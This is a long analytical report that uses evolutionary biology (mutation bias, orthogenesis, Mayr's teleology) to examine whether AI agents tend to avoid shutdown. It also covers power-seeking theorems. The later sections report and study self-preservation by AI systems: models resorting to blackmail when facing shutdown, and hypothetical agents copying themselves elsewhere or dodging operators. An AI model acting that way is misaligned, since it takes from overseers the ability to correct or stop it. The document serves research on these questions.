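Simpson took that argument from population genetics. In 1930 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher considered a harmful variant that mutation keeps producing and selection keeps removing. In the simplest case, the variant's frequency settles at about *u*/*s*, where *u* is the mutation rate and *s* is the variant's reproductive disadvantage. If the mutation occurs in 1 gene copy in 100,000 per generation and reduces its carriers' reproductive success by 1 per cent, selection holds the variant to about 1 copy in 1,000. Mutation rates are nearly always much smaller than the effects of selection,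 so Fisher concluded that theories in which mutation directs evolution "must be set aside".

His calculation shows that mutation can't usually establish a variant that selection opposes. But two beneficial variants may be possible, with neither yet present in the population. *Bias in the Introduction of Variation as an Orienting Factor in Evolution* (Yampolsky and Stoltzfus, 2001) showed that mutation can then strongly affect which one becomes established, even when mutation rates are tiny compared with the variants' selective advantages.

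Their model starts with a population in which every individual is of the same type. Two beneficial mutations are possible, with mutation rates *u*₁ and *u*₂ and selective advantages *s*₁ and *s*₂. A population of *N* individuals, each with two copies of the gene, produces about 2*Nu* new copies of a given mutation per generation. Most of these disappear by chance, because even a slightly superior animal may die young or leave no offspring. The probability that a new beneficial copy escapes this fate and spreads through the whole population is about 2*s*. Multiplying the two quantities gives 4*Nus*, the rate at which successful copies arise. When mutations are rare enough for the population to deal with them one at a time, the odds of the second outcome against the first are therefore:

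(*u*₂/*u*₁) × (*s*₂/*s*₁)

Suppose that the second mutation arises ten times as often as the first but brings only half the advantage. For a population of 1,000, the figures might be:

| | First mutation | Second mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation rate per gene copy per generation | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Selective advantage | 2% | 1% |
| New copies per generation | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Chance that a new copy spreads | 4% | 2% |
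| Successful copies per generation | 0.00008 | 0.0004 |

The odds are 10 × ½, or 5 to 1, in favour of the less advantageous mutation. If many separate populations started from the same state, about five in six would end up with it. An observer who saw only the results might wrongly infer that it was the better adaptation, or that some inner force drove the populations towards it.

Stronger selection doesn't help the better mutation unless it changes the ratio between the two advantages. If both advantages become ten times as large, the odds stay at five to one. Stoltzfus confirmed this in simulations that varied the strength of selection two-hundredfold. Lowering both mutation rates doesn't weaken the bias either, and brings the results closer to the formula. This is why he rejects describing mutation and selection as opposing forces. The frequent mutation usually becomes established before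 the better one has had a chance to spread, without overpowering selection.

Mutation bias loses its effect if both variants are already common enough to compete. Stoltzfus compares a sushi conveyor belt with a buffet. A customer who prefers tuna may still eat more salmon from the belt if five times as much salmon comes past, but at a buffet he can go straight to the tuna. In Stoltzfus's simulations, starting each variant at a frequency of 0.5 per cent made the mutation bias practically irrelevant, even when one mutation rate was many times the other.

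A bias can also produce a sustained trend, which is what supporters of orthogenesis wanted to explain. In simulations of an evolving protein, Stoltzfus made some chemical changes to its gene more frequent than others and allowed only beneficial changes to spread. When steady improvement from any starting point could reach a single best sequence, the bias affected the order of changes but not the final sequence. When there were many local optima, sequences that any single change would make worse, the bias also affected where evolution stopped. Such a trend has an internal cause, but it depends on a measurable mutation rate and on which improvements remain, so it does not support the idea that a lineage keeps growing an organ that has become harmful.

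### Experiments on biased variation

Horton, Flanagan and colleagues (2021), in *A mutational hotspot that determines highly repeatable evolution can be built*, describe a clear test. They used a strain of the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that could not swim because it lacked a working control gene for its flagella, the whip-like structures that propel it. On soft agar, mutants that could swim again spread outwards to fresh food. In 23 of 24 separate populations, the bacteria regained the ability to swim through the same change to one DNA letter in the gene *ntrB*.

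Selection might have produced this repetition if the common mutation made the best swimmers. To check, Horton and colleagues put the common mutant on the same plate as two rivals with different mutations in the same gene, starting with equal numbers of each. The common mutant led the spread in only 4 of 15 trials, while one rival led in 8 and the other in 3. They then altered six DNA letters around the site without changing the gene's protein. The common mutation went from appearing in more than 95 per cent of populations to appearing in none. When they made the reverse alterations in a related strain that had never used this mutation, it appeared in 80 per cent of populations. Because the protein stayed the same, the edits changed how readily the mutation arose and not how much it helped the bacteria.

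This mutational hotspot is an extreme case, but ordinary biases matter too. A change from one DNA letter to another is called a transition if the two letters are chemically similar and a transversion if they are not. Each of the four letters can undergo one transition and two transversions, so if the type of change made no difference, about a third of adaptive changes should be transitions. In most species, however, transitions arise more often than this. Stoltzfus and McCandlish collected adaptive protein changes that had occurred independently at least twice. Laboratory studies yielded 304 transitions and 85 transversions, compared with about 130 transitions expected if they made up a third of the total. Cases from nature yielded 132 transitions and 99 transversions, compared with about 77 transitions expected.

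This excess would not be evidence of a mutation bias if transitions were better for the organism. Stoltzfus and McCandlish considered this possibility, but systematic measurements of fitness had shown hardly any difference between transitions and transversions. Even so, the natural cases are weaker evidence than the bacterial experiment, because nobody controlled the mutation rates or watched the changes happen.

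The size of the effect depends on how much the candidates differ in how often they arise and in how likely they are to spread. Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution*, review an experiment in which 284 bacterial cultures evolved resistance to the antibiotic rifampicin. Among the resistance mutations with measured rates, the rate varied thirtyfold, while the expected chance of spreading varied only about twofold. The two most common mutations had mid-range fitness. Mutation rate was a better guide than fitness to which mutations evolved, because the candidates differed more in rate.

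Simpson was therefore right that an internal bias can seldom overcome selection, but wrong to infer that it can seldom influence the direction of evolution. When several changes would be improvements, a bias can determine which one a lineage acquires, and related lineages with the same bias will often acquire the same one.

### Human text as a common ancestor

Large language models have something like a common ancestor in the human writing used for pretraining. Their developers use much of the same public text, written by people who mostly wanted to stay alive. It includes many characters who flee danger or plead for their lives, as well as stories about computers that resist being switched off. A network trained to predict this text may learn to give self-protective continuations a high probability when a passage describes a threat to the speaker's existence. If models from several companies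 then avoided shutdown, the resemblance could be a case of parallelism.

In some experiments, models facing shutdown resorted to blackmail. Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, attributes this behaviour to "a statistical pattern inherited from training data saturated with human self-preservation instinct". Mao thinks it less likely that the models worked out for themselves that survival would serve their goals, because current models do not, in Mao's view, derive instrumental goals independently. That premise is doubtful, since an agent has to set intermediate goals to complete a long programming task. Even Heylighen, who denies that language models have drives, accepts that they can form goals subordinate to a user's. A model might therefore avoid shutdown because of inherited patterns, reasoning about its task, or both.

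Heylighen explains more fully how models absorb values from text, but he does not say they inherit self-preservation. His example is the unfinished sentence "Killing innocent people is". A model continues it with a condemnation because human authors usually would, and it needs no separate moral rule to do so. He calls these values "acquired preferences", in contrast to the inherent values of organisms. He expects them to be mostly benign, since people generally condemn harmful conduct in published writing.

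The process he describes could also transmit other patterns. If human writing makes a model likely to condemn murder, it could also make the model likely to plead for its own survival, and a model that acted on that pattern would be protecting itself without any biological drive. Heylighen comes close to conceding this when he discusses Bostrom's imagined AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. He argues that nothing in a language model's training would suggest using human flesh as raw material, "except perhaps reading the commentaries" on that thought experiment. The training text also includes discussions of AI systems that fight for survival.

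Whether "parallelism" is the right word depends on when the behaviour appears. If models already avoid shutdown after pretraining, they have inherited the same trait from similar text. The definition of parallelism that Simpson and Haas considered in 1946 fits better if pretraining only makes the behaviour easy to produce and each company's later training brings it out separately. Models that share a pretrained network, or that learned from one another's outputs, are not independent cases, so ten such models do not count as ten confirmations.

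### What later training does to the inheritance

An inherited bias may not survive the rest of training. For example, a model might be trained by reinforcement in a simulated office where a scheduled shutdown will interrupt its work. Before this training, it copies itself to another machine in 10 of every 1,000 attempts and asks the operator for more time in 1 of every 1,000. Both let it finish, but asking earns twice the reward. With only a few hundred attempts, training may never produce a request for more time, and in that case it can reinforce only copying. With millions of attempts, both behaviors will occur many times, and the difference in reward is much more likely to determine which one the model learns.

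The biological formula doesn't give the exact odds here, because reinforcement learning gradually adjusts the probabilities of many actions rather than depending on the spread of one mutation. But the example shows why the explanation has to include both pretraining and reward. Further training could make copying rare despite its head start if copying were penalized, or turn it from an occasional response into a habit if it received the higher reward.

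Heylighen thinks developers' choices mostly work against self-preservation. Developers select models for usefulness, which he thinks tends to make the models submissive and too eager to please. He makes an exception for agents selected for their ability to reproduce independently, since these could evolve values that conflict with human ones. Agents derived from the same pretrained network could therefore turn out very differently, depending on what they are selected for.

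Mao also believes that developers can replace an inherited pattern, and reports an attempt to shift the language associated with it. A model was fine-tuned, or trained further, on 500 artificial texts that expressed acceptance of one's own end. Its writing then changed in the predicted direction on all five of Mao's linguistic measures. A comparison with different training material indicated that these particular texts caused the change.

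This is evidence that a small amount of training can change how a model writes about endings, but not that it would change what the model does when someone tries to shut it down. Mao draws a similar distinction between a system that has no preference for continuing and one that has the preference but has learned not to express it. Even completely removing the inherited pattern would not affect the reason claim, which is based on a model's goals and not on its training text.

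### Measuring the bias first

"The models inherited it from human text" explains no more than "the lineage had an inner tendency" if the only evidence for the inherited bias is the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Biologists avoid this problem by measuring mutation rates separately from the adaptations they want to explain. Cano and colleagues describe an example in baker's yeast, *Escherichia coli* and the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. The researchers compared independent estimates of how often six types of DNA change arise in each species with the changes that had spread during adaptation. In all three species, the types of mutation that arose more often also accounted for more of the adaptive changes, roughly in proportion.

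For language models, researchers could make the corresponding measurement before reinforcement learning by putting a pretrained model in many situations that involve shutdown and recording how often it produces each response. They could then predict which responses later training would strengthen under a stated reward, and repeat the process with a model whose pretraining text contained fewer stories about survival. It would be evidence against the inheritance hypothesis if the initial frequencies didn't help predict the later behaviour, or if changing the text made no difference.

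The hypothesis also predicts that an agent trained from scratch in the simulated warehouse will show no special readiness to avoid the off switch in its first attempts, because it has never learned from human writing, including stories about death or rebellious computers. If it later learns to avoid the switch because interruptions reduce its deliveries, its resemblance to a language model that avoids shutdown is closer to convergence, and human text cannot explain both cases of avoidance.

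## Mayr's objections to teleology and the requirements they set

Someone who sees the warehouse agent avoid its off switch will probably say it moves away in order to keep delivering. Biologists describe animals the same way: a turtle swims to shore in order to lay her eggs, and a wood thrush flies south in order to escape the winter. Philosophers call such statements teleological, from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal, and many have tried to remove teleology from science. Ernst Mayr agreed with the biologists who thought they would lose too much by giving it up, and he spent some thirty years working out which statements about goals they could keep.

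Mayr began with an article on cause and effect in 1961, followed it with a longer analysis in 1974, and revised both for a 1988 book of essays. In *The Idea of Teleology*, Mayr (1992) replied to his critics and classified the different things people had called teleological. Junger (1993), a law professor, sent extracts from the revised essays to an academic mailing list as *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr* and said he found much of the material objectionable.

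### Four objections to talk of goals

In the 1974 essay Mayr collected four traditional objections to teleological language, and he accepted that any version worth keeping had to survive all of them. According to the objections in Junger's extracts, a person who explains something by a goal:

- endorses a theological or metaphysical doctrine that nobody can verify;
- rejects physical and chemical explanation, by accepting an account of living things that does not apply to the rest of nature;
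- treats a future goal as the cause of a present event;
- credits plants and animals with human qualities such as intention, planning and consciousness.

Mayr agreed that the complaint about unverifiable doctrines had once been fair. The philosopher Henri Bergson explained evolution by an *élan vital*, or vital impulse, and the embryologist Hans Driesch explained development by entelechy. Mayr thought that such writers "merely replaced the unknown *x* by a different unknown *y* or *z*". The universal claim about AI risks the same fault, even without appealing to the supernatural, because an ordinary word like "drive" can also name an unknown cause without explaining it.

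To the objection about physical explanation, Mayr replied that cells carry out the instructions in DNA by ordinary chemistry, even though nothing in inanimate nature except man-made machines has anything comparable to those instructions. A computer also obeys physical laws at every step, yet nobody could explain what it does without mentioning information and instructions. The objection matters little for trained agents, because nobody supposes that software breaks the laws of physics.

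The problem of future causes is more serious. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite pointed out in 1954 that an ordinary cause comes before its effect or at the same time, whereas a teleological explanation refers to something that may not have happened yet. A bird sets off in August, before winter has made food scarce, so the later shortage can't cause it to leave. The goal may not even exist. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) mentions the salmon whose native stream has dried up. Mayr answers that the animal carries a program, which contains the goal and exists before the journey starts. Similarly, tomorrow's deliveries can't make the warehouse agent dodge the operator today. The cause must already be present, either as a habit that earlier rewards left in the parameters or as a prediction that being switched off will reduce deliveries.

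In 1992 Mayr refused to use "purpose" and "intention" for animals and plants, to avoid anthropomorphism, and treated "goal-directed" as a purely descriptive term. He had been less strict in 1961, when he wrote that migrating birds act "purposefully". He also left deliberate human action out of his analysis to avoid disputes in psychology, although he thought much of it was the same in kind as a predator stalking its prey. He wanted terms that an observer could define by what the animal does. For an AI agent, "avoids shutdown" meets that standard once an experimenter has specified which actions count, unlike "is afraid to die".

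The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) adds a complaint missing from Mayr's list, that nobody can test claims about goals. This may be the most damaging complaint for predictions about AI, because a defender can use a proviso like Omohundro's to excuse any failed prediction.

### Programs and falling stones

Mayr believed that philosophers had failed to settle the question because they treated teleology as a single thing. He divided it into four:

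| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Teleomatic process | Reaches an end state through natural laws alone | Hot iron cools to the temperature of its surroundings |
| Teleonomic process | Owes its goal-directedness to a program | A bird migrates |
| Adapted feature | A structure that natural selection produced and that helps the organism | Valves in the veins let blood flow only one way |
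| Cosmic teleology | A tendency of the whole world, or of evolution, towards a goal | Life advances towards perfection |

Mayr regarded teleomatic processes, teleonomic processes and adapted features as real and entirely material. Once biologists had explained these, he thought, nothing remained for cosmic teleology to explain. He also thought it misleading to call an adapted feature teleological, because a stationary structure isn't moving toward a goal. Okasha agrees, since we can ask what a stag's antlers are for, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is.

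The philosopher Eve-Marie Engels challenged the line between teleomatic and teleonomic processes. She asked why we shouldn't say that a dropped stone has a program for falling, since we can predict that it will fall. Mayr replied that, by this reasoning, a stone that falls in the mountains and kills a person had a program for killing. He argued that natural laws lead to very general end states, whereas a program leads to a highly specific one, so being able to predict an outcome does not prove that there is a program for it. Similarly, even if we could reliably predict that advanced AI agents will end up avoiding shutdown, the prediction alone would not show that any of them has this as a goal.

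Mayr defined a program as "coded or prearranged information" that controls a process and leads it towards a goal. The program must be material and must exist before the process begins. Some programs are closed, with complete instructions in the genes, as seems to be the case for most insect instincts. Others are open to experience. A newly hatched gosling has a program for following its parent, but it learns which moving object to treat as the parent. A program need not consist of genes. When a turkey displays to a hen, a program in his nervous system controls the movements. His genes guided its construction, but it works independently of them. A trained agent's policy is similar in this respect, because the training procedure built it and is no longer needed to run it.

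In 1943, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and two colleagues had offered a rival account that defined goal-directed behaviour by negative feedback, the correction of errors on the way to a target. In Junger's extracts, Mayr objects that feedback makes the pursuit of a goal more precise but does not determine the goal. A person chooses the temperature a thermostat maintains, and a naval officer chooses the ship a torpedo will hit.

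A language model working on a user's task is in some ways like the torpedo, since much of its goal comes from the prompt. It is also like the gosling, because its parameters determine how it interprets the prompt and what it does next. Before attributing an agent's avoidance of shutdown to a goal from its training, an investigator should therefore check whether the user told it to finish the job no matter what.

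### Why a history cannot have a goal

Mayr held in 1961 that a programmed individual can act purposefully but a historical process cannot. He illustrated the difference with a warbler that left his summer place in New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. Woodford (2016), in *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, uses the warbler to explain Mayr's distinction between proximate causes, which operate in the individual, and ultimate causes, which lie in the history of its species. Shorter days had made the bird ready to leave, and a sudden drop in temperature set it off. It responded this way because those of its ancestors that migrated had reproduced successfully, which did not require natural selection to have a goal.

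Mayr accepted that natural selection is an optimisation process, but he denied that it has a definite goal. Selection starts anew in every generation, and the traits it favours change so often that evolution follows a zigzag course. Evolution also often leads into fatal dead ends. Biologists can judge only afterwards whether a change improved adaptation. Mayr also warned against confusing a goal with a mere endpoint, such as the end of a rainstorm, since philosophers had used *telos* for both.

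Mayr showed how to rewrite misleading statements about purpose. A biologist might say that species have evolved barriers to interbreeding in order to protect their genetic integrity. According to Mayr, this should mean only that individuals that avoided hybridising reproduced more successfully than those that did not. We can rewrite statements about training in the same way. "Training taught the agent to dodge the operator in order to protect its reward" becomes "attempts in which the agent dodged the operator earned more reward, and the updates made such attempts more frequent". The original statement explains the agent's behaviour only if there is evidence for the rewritten one.

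Mayr thought orthogenesis was wrong to give evolution the kind of built-in program that only an individual has. A fertilised egg contains instructions that lead to an adult, and supporters of orthogenesis supposed that something similar guided a whole lineage. But the course of evolution, including the branching history of the horse, was far too irregular for that. This criticism fits Nägeli's perfecting principle well. Mayr also called orthogenesis "a strictly finalistic principle", which is unfair to Eimer, who appealed to laws of growth, and to Scott, who appealed to limits on variation, because neither explanation requires evolution to have a goal.

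He had been more careful in January 1948, when he was editor of the journal *Evolution*. He wrote to the palaeontologist R. H. Flower that "it might be well to abstain from use of the word 'orthogenesis'", because so many geneticists thought it implied a supernatural force. The recorded source of this remark is the letter, although some accounts place it in the journal *Nature*. Mayr was reporting how geneticists understood the word, and did not accuse everyone who used it of mysticism.

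Mayr's rule needs some adjustment before we apply it to training. Evolution has no program, but developers write the code that runs a training process, and the code specifies a quantity to increase. By Mayr's definition, a training run could count as teleonomic, with high reward as its goal. This does not make self-preservation the goal. If developers reward a robot for completed deliveries, the code contains no instruction to produce an agent that stays switched on, and avoiding shutdown is just one behaviour that may earn more reward. Training would aim at self-preservation if developers rewarded it directly, for example by giving the robot points for every minute it kept its battery charged. The robot's behaviour would then reflect the developers' choice, and would be poor evidence that agents with very different goals converge on self-preservation.

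Companies train many models, abandon some and build on others, and this wider history of AI has no single program. If successive models have become better at avoiding shutdown, someone can report that trend but can't explain it by saying that AI development is heading in that direction.

### Whether a trained agent qualifies

Mayr's texts give good grounds for calling a trained agent's behaviour teleonomic. In 1961 he included a programmed computer among the individuals that can act purposefully, and said that an animal acting on its genetic code is no more and no less purposive than such a computer. In the revised version of the 1974 essay, which Junger also excerpts, he says that the label applies whether a program came from a lucky mutation, slow selection or individual learning. He repeated in 1992 that a program's origin is "quite irrelevant for its definition". An agent's policy is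 stored in a physical medium, exists before the agent acts, and controls what it does, so it seems to meet the definition even though an algorithm adjusted it and nobody wrote it line by line.

Two statements in the 1992 paper support the opposite conclusion. Mayr had once suggested extending the word "teleonomic" to artefacts such as loaded dice, which somebody has altered to produce a wanted result. He withdrew that suggestion in the paper and wrote that "human artifacts are only analogs". He also wrote that each teleonomic program results from natural selection.

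The remark about artefacts makes most sense if it applies to things like dice, which contain no program. Mayr goes on to say that truly teleonomic activities depend on a program, and later insists that the programs of information theory and biology are strictly equivalent. The remark about natural selection is hard to reconcile with his view that origins don't matter. His open programs also already include information an animal learns. His definition therefore includes trained agents, though he never considered a case quite like theirs.

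Calling the behaviour teleonomic does not establish that its goal is self-preservation. The philosopher Larry Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that move up and down each day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant. He thought they benefited from a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks the benefit is probably something like avoiding predators. In either case, the plankton respond to light but benefit from something that usually accompanies it.

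The warehouse agent could be similar. Suppose every operator in the simulation wears a yellow jacket, and the agent learns to keep away from yellow jackets. This keeps it running, so it makes more deliveries, and training therefore strengthens the habit. The agent preserves itself in the broad sense, but if the operators changed to blue jackets, it might let them switch it off.

### What the word "program" can hide

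Hennig (2011), in *Teleonomy*, points out that Mayr says little about programs except that they make processes goal-directed. Mayr admitted that biologists knew little about the molecular basis of these programs and inferred their existence from behaviour. If behaviour is the only evidence for a program, explaining a bird's migration by a migration program is not much better than explaining a lineage's growth by its tendency to grow.

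The philosopher Ernest Nagel raised a related objection in 1977, arguing that we judge whether a process is goal-directed by watching it, not by inspecting a program we can't see. Okasha replies that Nagel confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how people find out that it is. This is a fair defence of Mayr's definition, but someone who uses the word "program" as an explanation still needs evidence that the program exists and does what they say.

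The same parameters produce everything a neural network does, from writing a sonnet to refusing a request. Saying that they contain a program for self-preservation therefore explains nothing until someone identifies which learned responses or internal states are responsible. This problem is easy to overlook because a developer can point to the file that contains the parameters, which may make the program seem less mysterious than an animal's.

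Hennig also thinks that Mayr mixed description with explanation. Colin Pittendrigh, who introduced "teleonomic" into biology in 1958, wanted biologists to be able to recognise and describe goal-directed behaviour without committing to a cause. Mayr made the cause part of the definition. If "teleonomic" means "goal-directed because of a program", biologists who found that a teleonomic behaviour had some other cause could only conclude that they had used the wrong word. It is safer to describe how an agent avoids shutdown first, and to investigate the cause separately.

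Hennig traces the word further back to the psychologist Floyd Allport, who used it in 1937. Allport distrusted explanations of behaviour by inner traits. He thought a trait was just a convenient way of predicting what a person would do, and dismissed the idea of a fundamental trait inside a person as a "useless tautology". An evaluator might likewise find that a model resists shutdown in nine tests out of ten and conclude that it has a self-preservation trait. That conclusion could help predict what the model will do in the next test, but it wouldn't explain why the model resisted in the earlier ones.

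Other biologists used "teleonomic" differently again, and the term lost ground after the 1970s, partly because philosophers had found a way to defend teleological explanation without it. In Wright's analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, a thing's function is an effect that explains why the thing is there. Pumping blood is the heart's function because animals have hearts today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. This explanation refers to the effects of earlier hearts, so it doesn't require anything in the future to act as a cause. The same reasoning works for a behaviour that earned reward in earlier attempts.

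Okasha calls Mayr's view of the genome as a controlling program "at best a metaphor", because genes respond constantly to their surroundings. The criticism applies less directly to a trained agent, whose parameters usually stay fixed while it works, although the same parameters can produce very different behaviour under different prompts. Okasha proposes that goal-directed processes may instead share an inner representation of the goal. Such a system can compare its actual state with the goal and act to reduce the difference, without being conscious of doing so. He isn't sure the proposal covers cases such as a tadpole's development into a frog. He thinks that if it fails, the processes people call goal-directed may have little in common except that they remind us of deliberate action.

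People are easily misled in this way. *Portia* spiders take long detours around obstacles to reach their prey, even when they lose sight of it, and they seem to study the route before setting off. Okasha describes experiments showing that the spiders follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view. An agent that reaches the off switch before its operator might also be following a simpler rule than its behaviour suggests.

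The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two ways to distinguish goal-directed action from habit. If a rat presses a lever for food, the experimenter can make the food unattractive and see whether the rat stops pressing. The experimenter can also make a different action produce the food and see whether the rat learns to switch. Okasha thinks requiring causal learning is too strict, but the first test is easy to adapt to a language-model agent that dodges shutdown while it has a task to finish. Suppose the user cancels the task and the agent understands this. If the agent stops dodging shutdown, it was probably doing so to finish the task. If it continues, it may be acting from habit or pursuing survival for its own sake, and the argument that shutdown would prevent it from finishing the task cannot explain its behavior.

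Woodford reads Mayr more radically, as an "error theorist" who thinks judgements about natural purposes are systematically false. On this reading, Mayr replaces the question of why the warbler migrates with the question of how it came to do so, and the bird has no real goal. But Mayr wrote in 1992 that many organic processes are "clearly goal-directed" and have their goals coded in programs, so he seems to have wanted to explain such goals rather than deny them. Woodford contrasts him with biologists who hold that natural selection gives organisms genuine purposes. The two sides would probably disagree about whether a trained agent really has goals, but both would have to explain causally how it came to behave as it does.

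### Six requirements

This report reconstructs the six requirements below from Mayr's essays, Simpson's treatment of the fossils and the wider dispute over orthogenesis. Neither Mayr nor Simpson listed conditions that an explanation of a trend must meet, and neither was writing about trained agents. The requirements apply to the claim that training tends to produce agents that avoid shutdown, and to explanations that attribute this tendency to selection.

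1. Name a present mechanism. Mayr complained that vitalists had replaced one unknown with another, and his critics made much the same complaint about his programs. The explanation must identify something in the agent as it is now, such as a learned response to the operator's approach, or a goal combined with an understanding of what shutdown would do to it. The evidence for this mechanism has to include more than the avoidance it is supposed to explain.

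2. Let no future benefit act as a cause. This comes from Mayr's reply to the objection about future goals. Past rewards can have shaped the agent, and it can act on a present prediction. "It avoids shutdown because survival will be useful" is acceptable only as an abbreviation for one of these.

3. Ascribe the goal to the agent and not to the process that produced it. Mayr allowed that a programmed individual can have a goal but denied that a history can. A training run can have a goal in his sense only if its code specifies one, and the code usually specifies success at a task.

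4. Show that the trait weakens or reverses when conditions change. Simpson argued that trends produced by selection depend on the conditions that sustain them, as tall teeth in horses depended on abrasive food. For an agent, the relevant conditions are those of training. A habit can outlast the reward that created it, so researchers need to change the reward and train again, and not just move the finished agent to new surroundings. If avoidance then stays equally common however they change the reward, selection by that reward does not explain it.

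5. Separate common selection from common ancestry. This was the point at issue between Schindewolf and Simpson. For AI models the rival causes are similar rewards and shared human text, and only a comparison of agents with different ancestries and different rewards can distinguish them.

6. Define the behaviour without borrowed human motives. Mayr wanted descriptions of goal-directed behaviour that did not assume intention or consciousness. Researchers can count how often an agent disables a switch, copies itself elsewhere or delays an operator. They may later find reasons to say that it wants to survive, but they can't build that conclusion into the definition of what they are counting.

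## Arguments and theorems that self-preservation is useful for most goals

An agent that stays on can often choose among several outcomes, while switching off leaves it with only one. If we know nothing about what the agent wants, its favourite outcome is more likely to be one that requires staying on. Researchers have proved theorems based on this argument, and philosophers have disputed how much the theorems can predict.

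### A choice between switching off and staying on

Suppose an agent can either switch off or stay on and then choose any one of *k* end states. It gives each of the *k* + 1 outcomes a value and takes the best. An observer who is ignorant of its goals treats the values as independent draws from one continuous distribution, so that ties have no chance of occurring. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest value, and the probability that switching off is best is:

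1/(*k* + 1)

Staying on is best in three draws out of four when *k* = 3, and in 99 out of 100 when *k* = 99. The shape of the distribution makes no difference, because only the order of the values affects the choice. When the agent stays on, it does so because the outcome it likes best requires it, not because it values staying on for its own sake.

The agent also needs control over what happens next. If staying on led to one of three end states at random, the agent would compare the value of switching off with the average value of those three states. For values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, each option would be better half the time.

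Suppose the agent can again choose its end state, but staying on lowers the value it gets by *c*, perhaps because it has to evade an operator. Switching off is then more likely to be best. With *k* = 3 and values between 0 and 1, the probability rises from 25 per cent to *c* + (1 − *c*⁴)/4, which is about 45 per cent when *c* is 0.2 and about 55 per cent when *c* is 0.3.

### What "most reward functions" means

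Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a much more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; final version 2021). They model the world as a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to every state. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count.

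Their method starts with any reward function and reassigns its values among the states, so nobody has to draw rewards at random. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can finish with either an apple or a cherry. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in the other four, so survival is best in two-thirds of the arrangements. The formula gives the same answer for *k* = 2.

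Turner and colleagues define "most" by counting rearrangements of a reward function, which they compare to voters. In their sense, most reward functions favour one option over another if, for every starting reward function, at least as many rearrangements favour the first option as favour the second. Each rearrangement has one vote, even if no developer would ever choose it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be likelier than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

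The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose the region on the right contains a copy of the region on the left, with the same layout under different labels, and some further states as well. If a reward function makes going left better, swapping the rewards of the left region with those of its copy makes going right better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so each one that favors going left is matched with a different one that favors going right. At least as many reward functions therefore favor going right as favor going left.

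Turner and colleagues model shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave. They consider an agent that cares only about its average reward in the very long run and can settle permanently in any of several states. They prove that, for any given one of these states, most reward functions make it optimal to settle in a different one. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid shutdown. They have a similar theorem about keeping options open for other discount rates, but it requires a closer match between the parts of the environment that the agent's choices lead to, and fewer environments meet this condition. In their main example, if rewards are drawn independently, an agent that cares only about the next step is equally likely to go either way.

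They also define an agent's power in a state *s* as its ability to achieve a wide range of goals from there:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the greatest discounted reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and the average covers many reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for being in *s* now, because the agent can't change it. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. With rewards drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of ½, since the agent must accept whatever reward it gets there. A state that lets the agent settle in either of two places can have a power of ⅔, the average of the larger of two draws.

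The claim that optimal agents seek power needs a proof because it is not true by definition, and it holds only under stated conditions. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which one path leads to a position with access to three end states, and another leads more directly to two of the three. The first position has more power (¾ against ⅔), but the second path is best for two-thirds of randomly drawn reward functions, because the first would be a detour.

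Turner and colleagues mention convergent evolution, such as the repeated evolution of flight, as a related case. In both cases, the structure of the environment explains the resemblance without common ancestry. But flight spread because animals that could fly left more offspring, whereas the theorem involves no such process because the agent is optimal by assumption.

### Agents that are not optimal

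Trained agents seldom find the best possible policy. Turner and colleagues point out that a person could in principle pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that he has the power to win the lottery.

Turner and Tadepalli therefore replace optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a list of values, and gives a probability for each outcome. The procedure is retargetable from death to survival if a single rearrangement turns every setting where it favours death into one where it favours survival. If *n* different rearrangements do this and never produce the same setting twice, the procedure favours survival in at least *n* times as many settings as it favours death.

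We can apply several decision rules to the six arrangements of values in the Pac-Man example and count how often each rule makes survival more likely than death:

| Decision rule | Survival likelier | Equal | Death likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest value | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Take the lowest value | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose at random, strongly favouring higher values | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
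| Choose an outcome at random, ignoring values | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always take death | 0 | 0 | 6 |

An agent that pursues the outcome it values least survives as often as one that pursues the outcome it values most. The rule that ignores values makes survival more likely than death however the values are arranged, because two of the three outcomes involve survival. Only this last rule isn't retargetable. Retargetability is therefore a very broad condition, and meeting it doesn't mean that an agent avoids death for a reason.

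The result also depends on what the procedure chooses between, because the bias is towards the larger set of options, whether or not they let the agent survive. Turner and Tadepalli note that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a random destination. In the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five possible first actions, including climbing down a ladder. If only the ladder could save the player's life, a procedure retargetable over first actions would usually take one of the other four and die.

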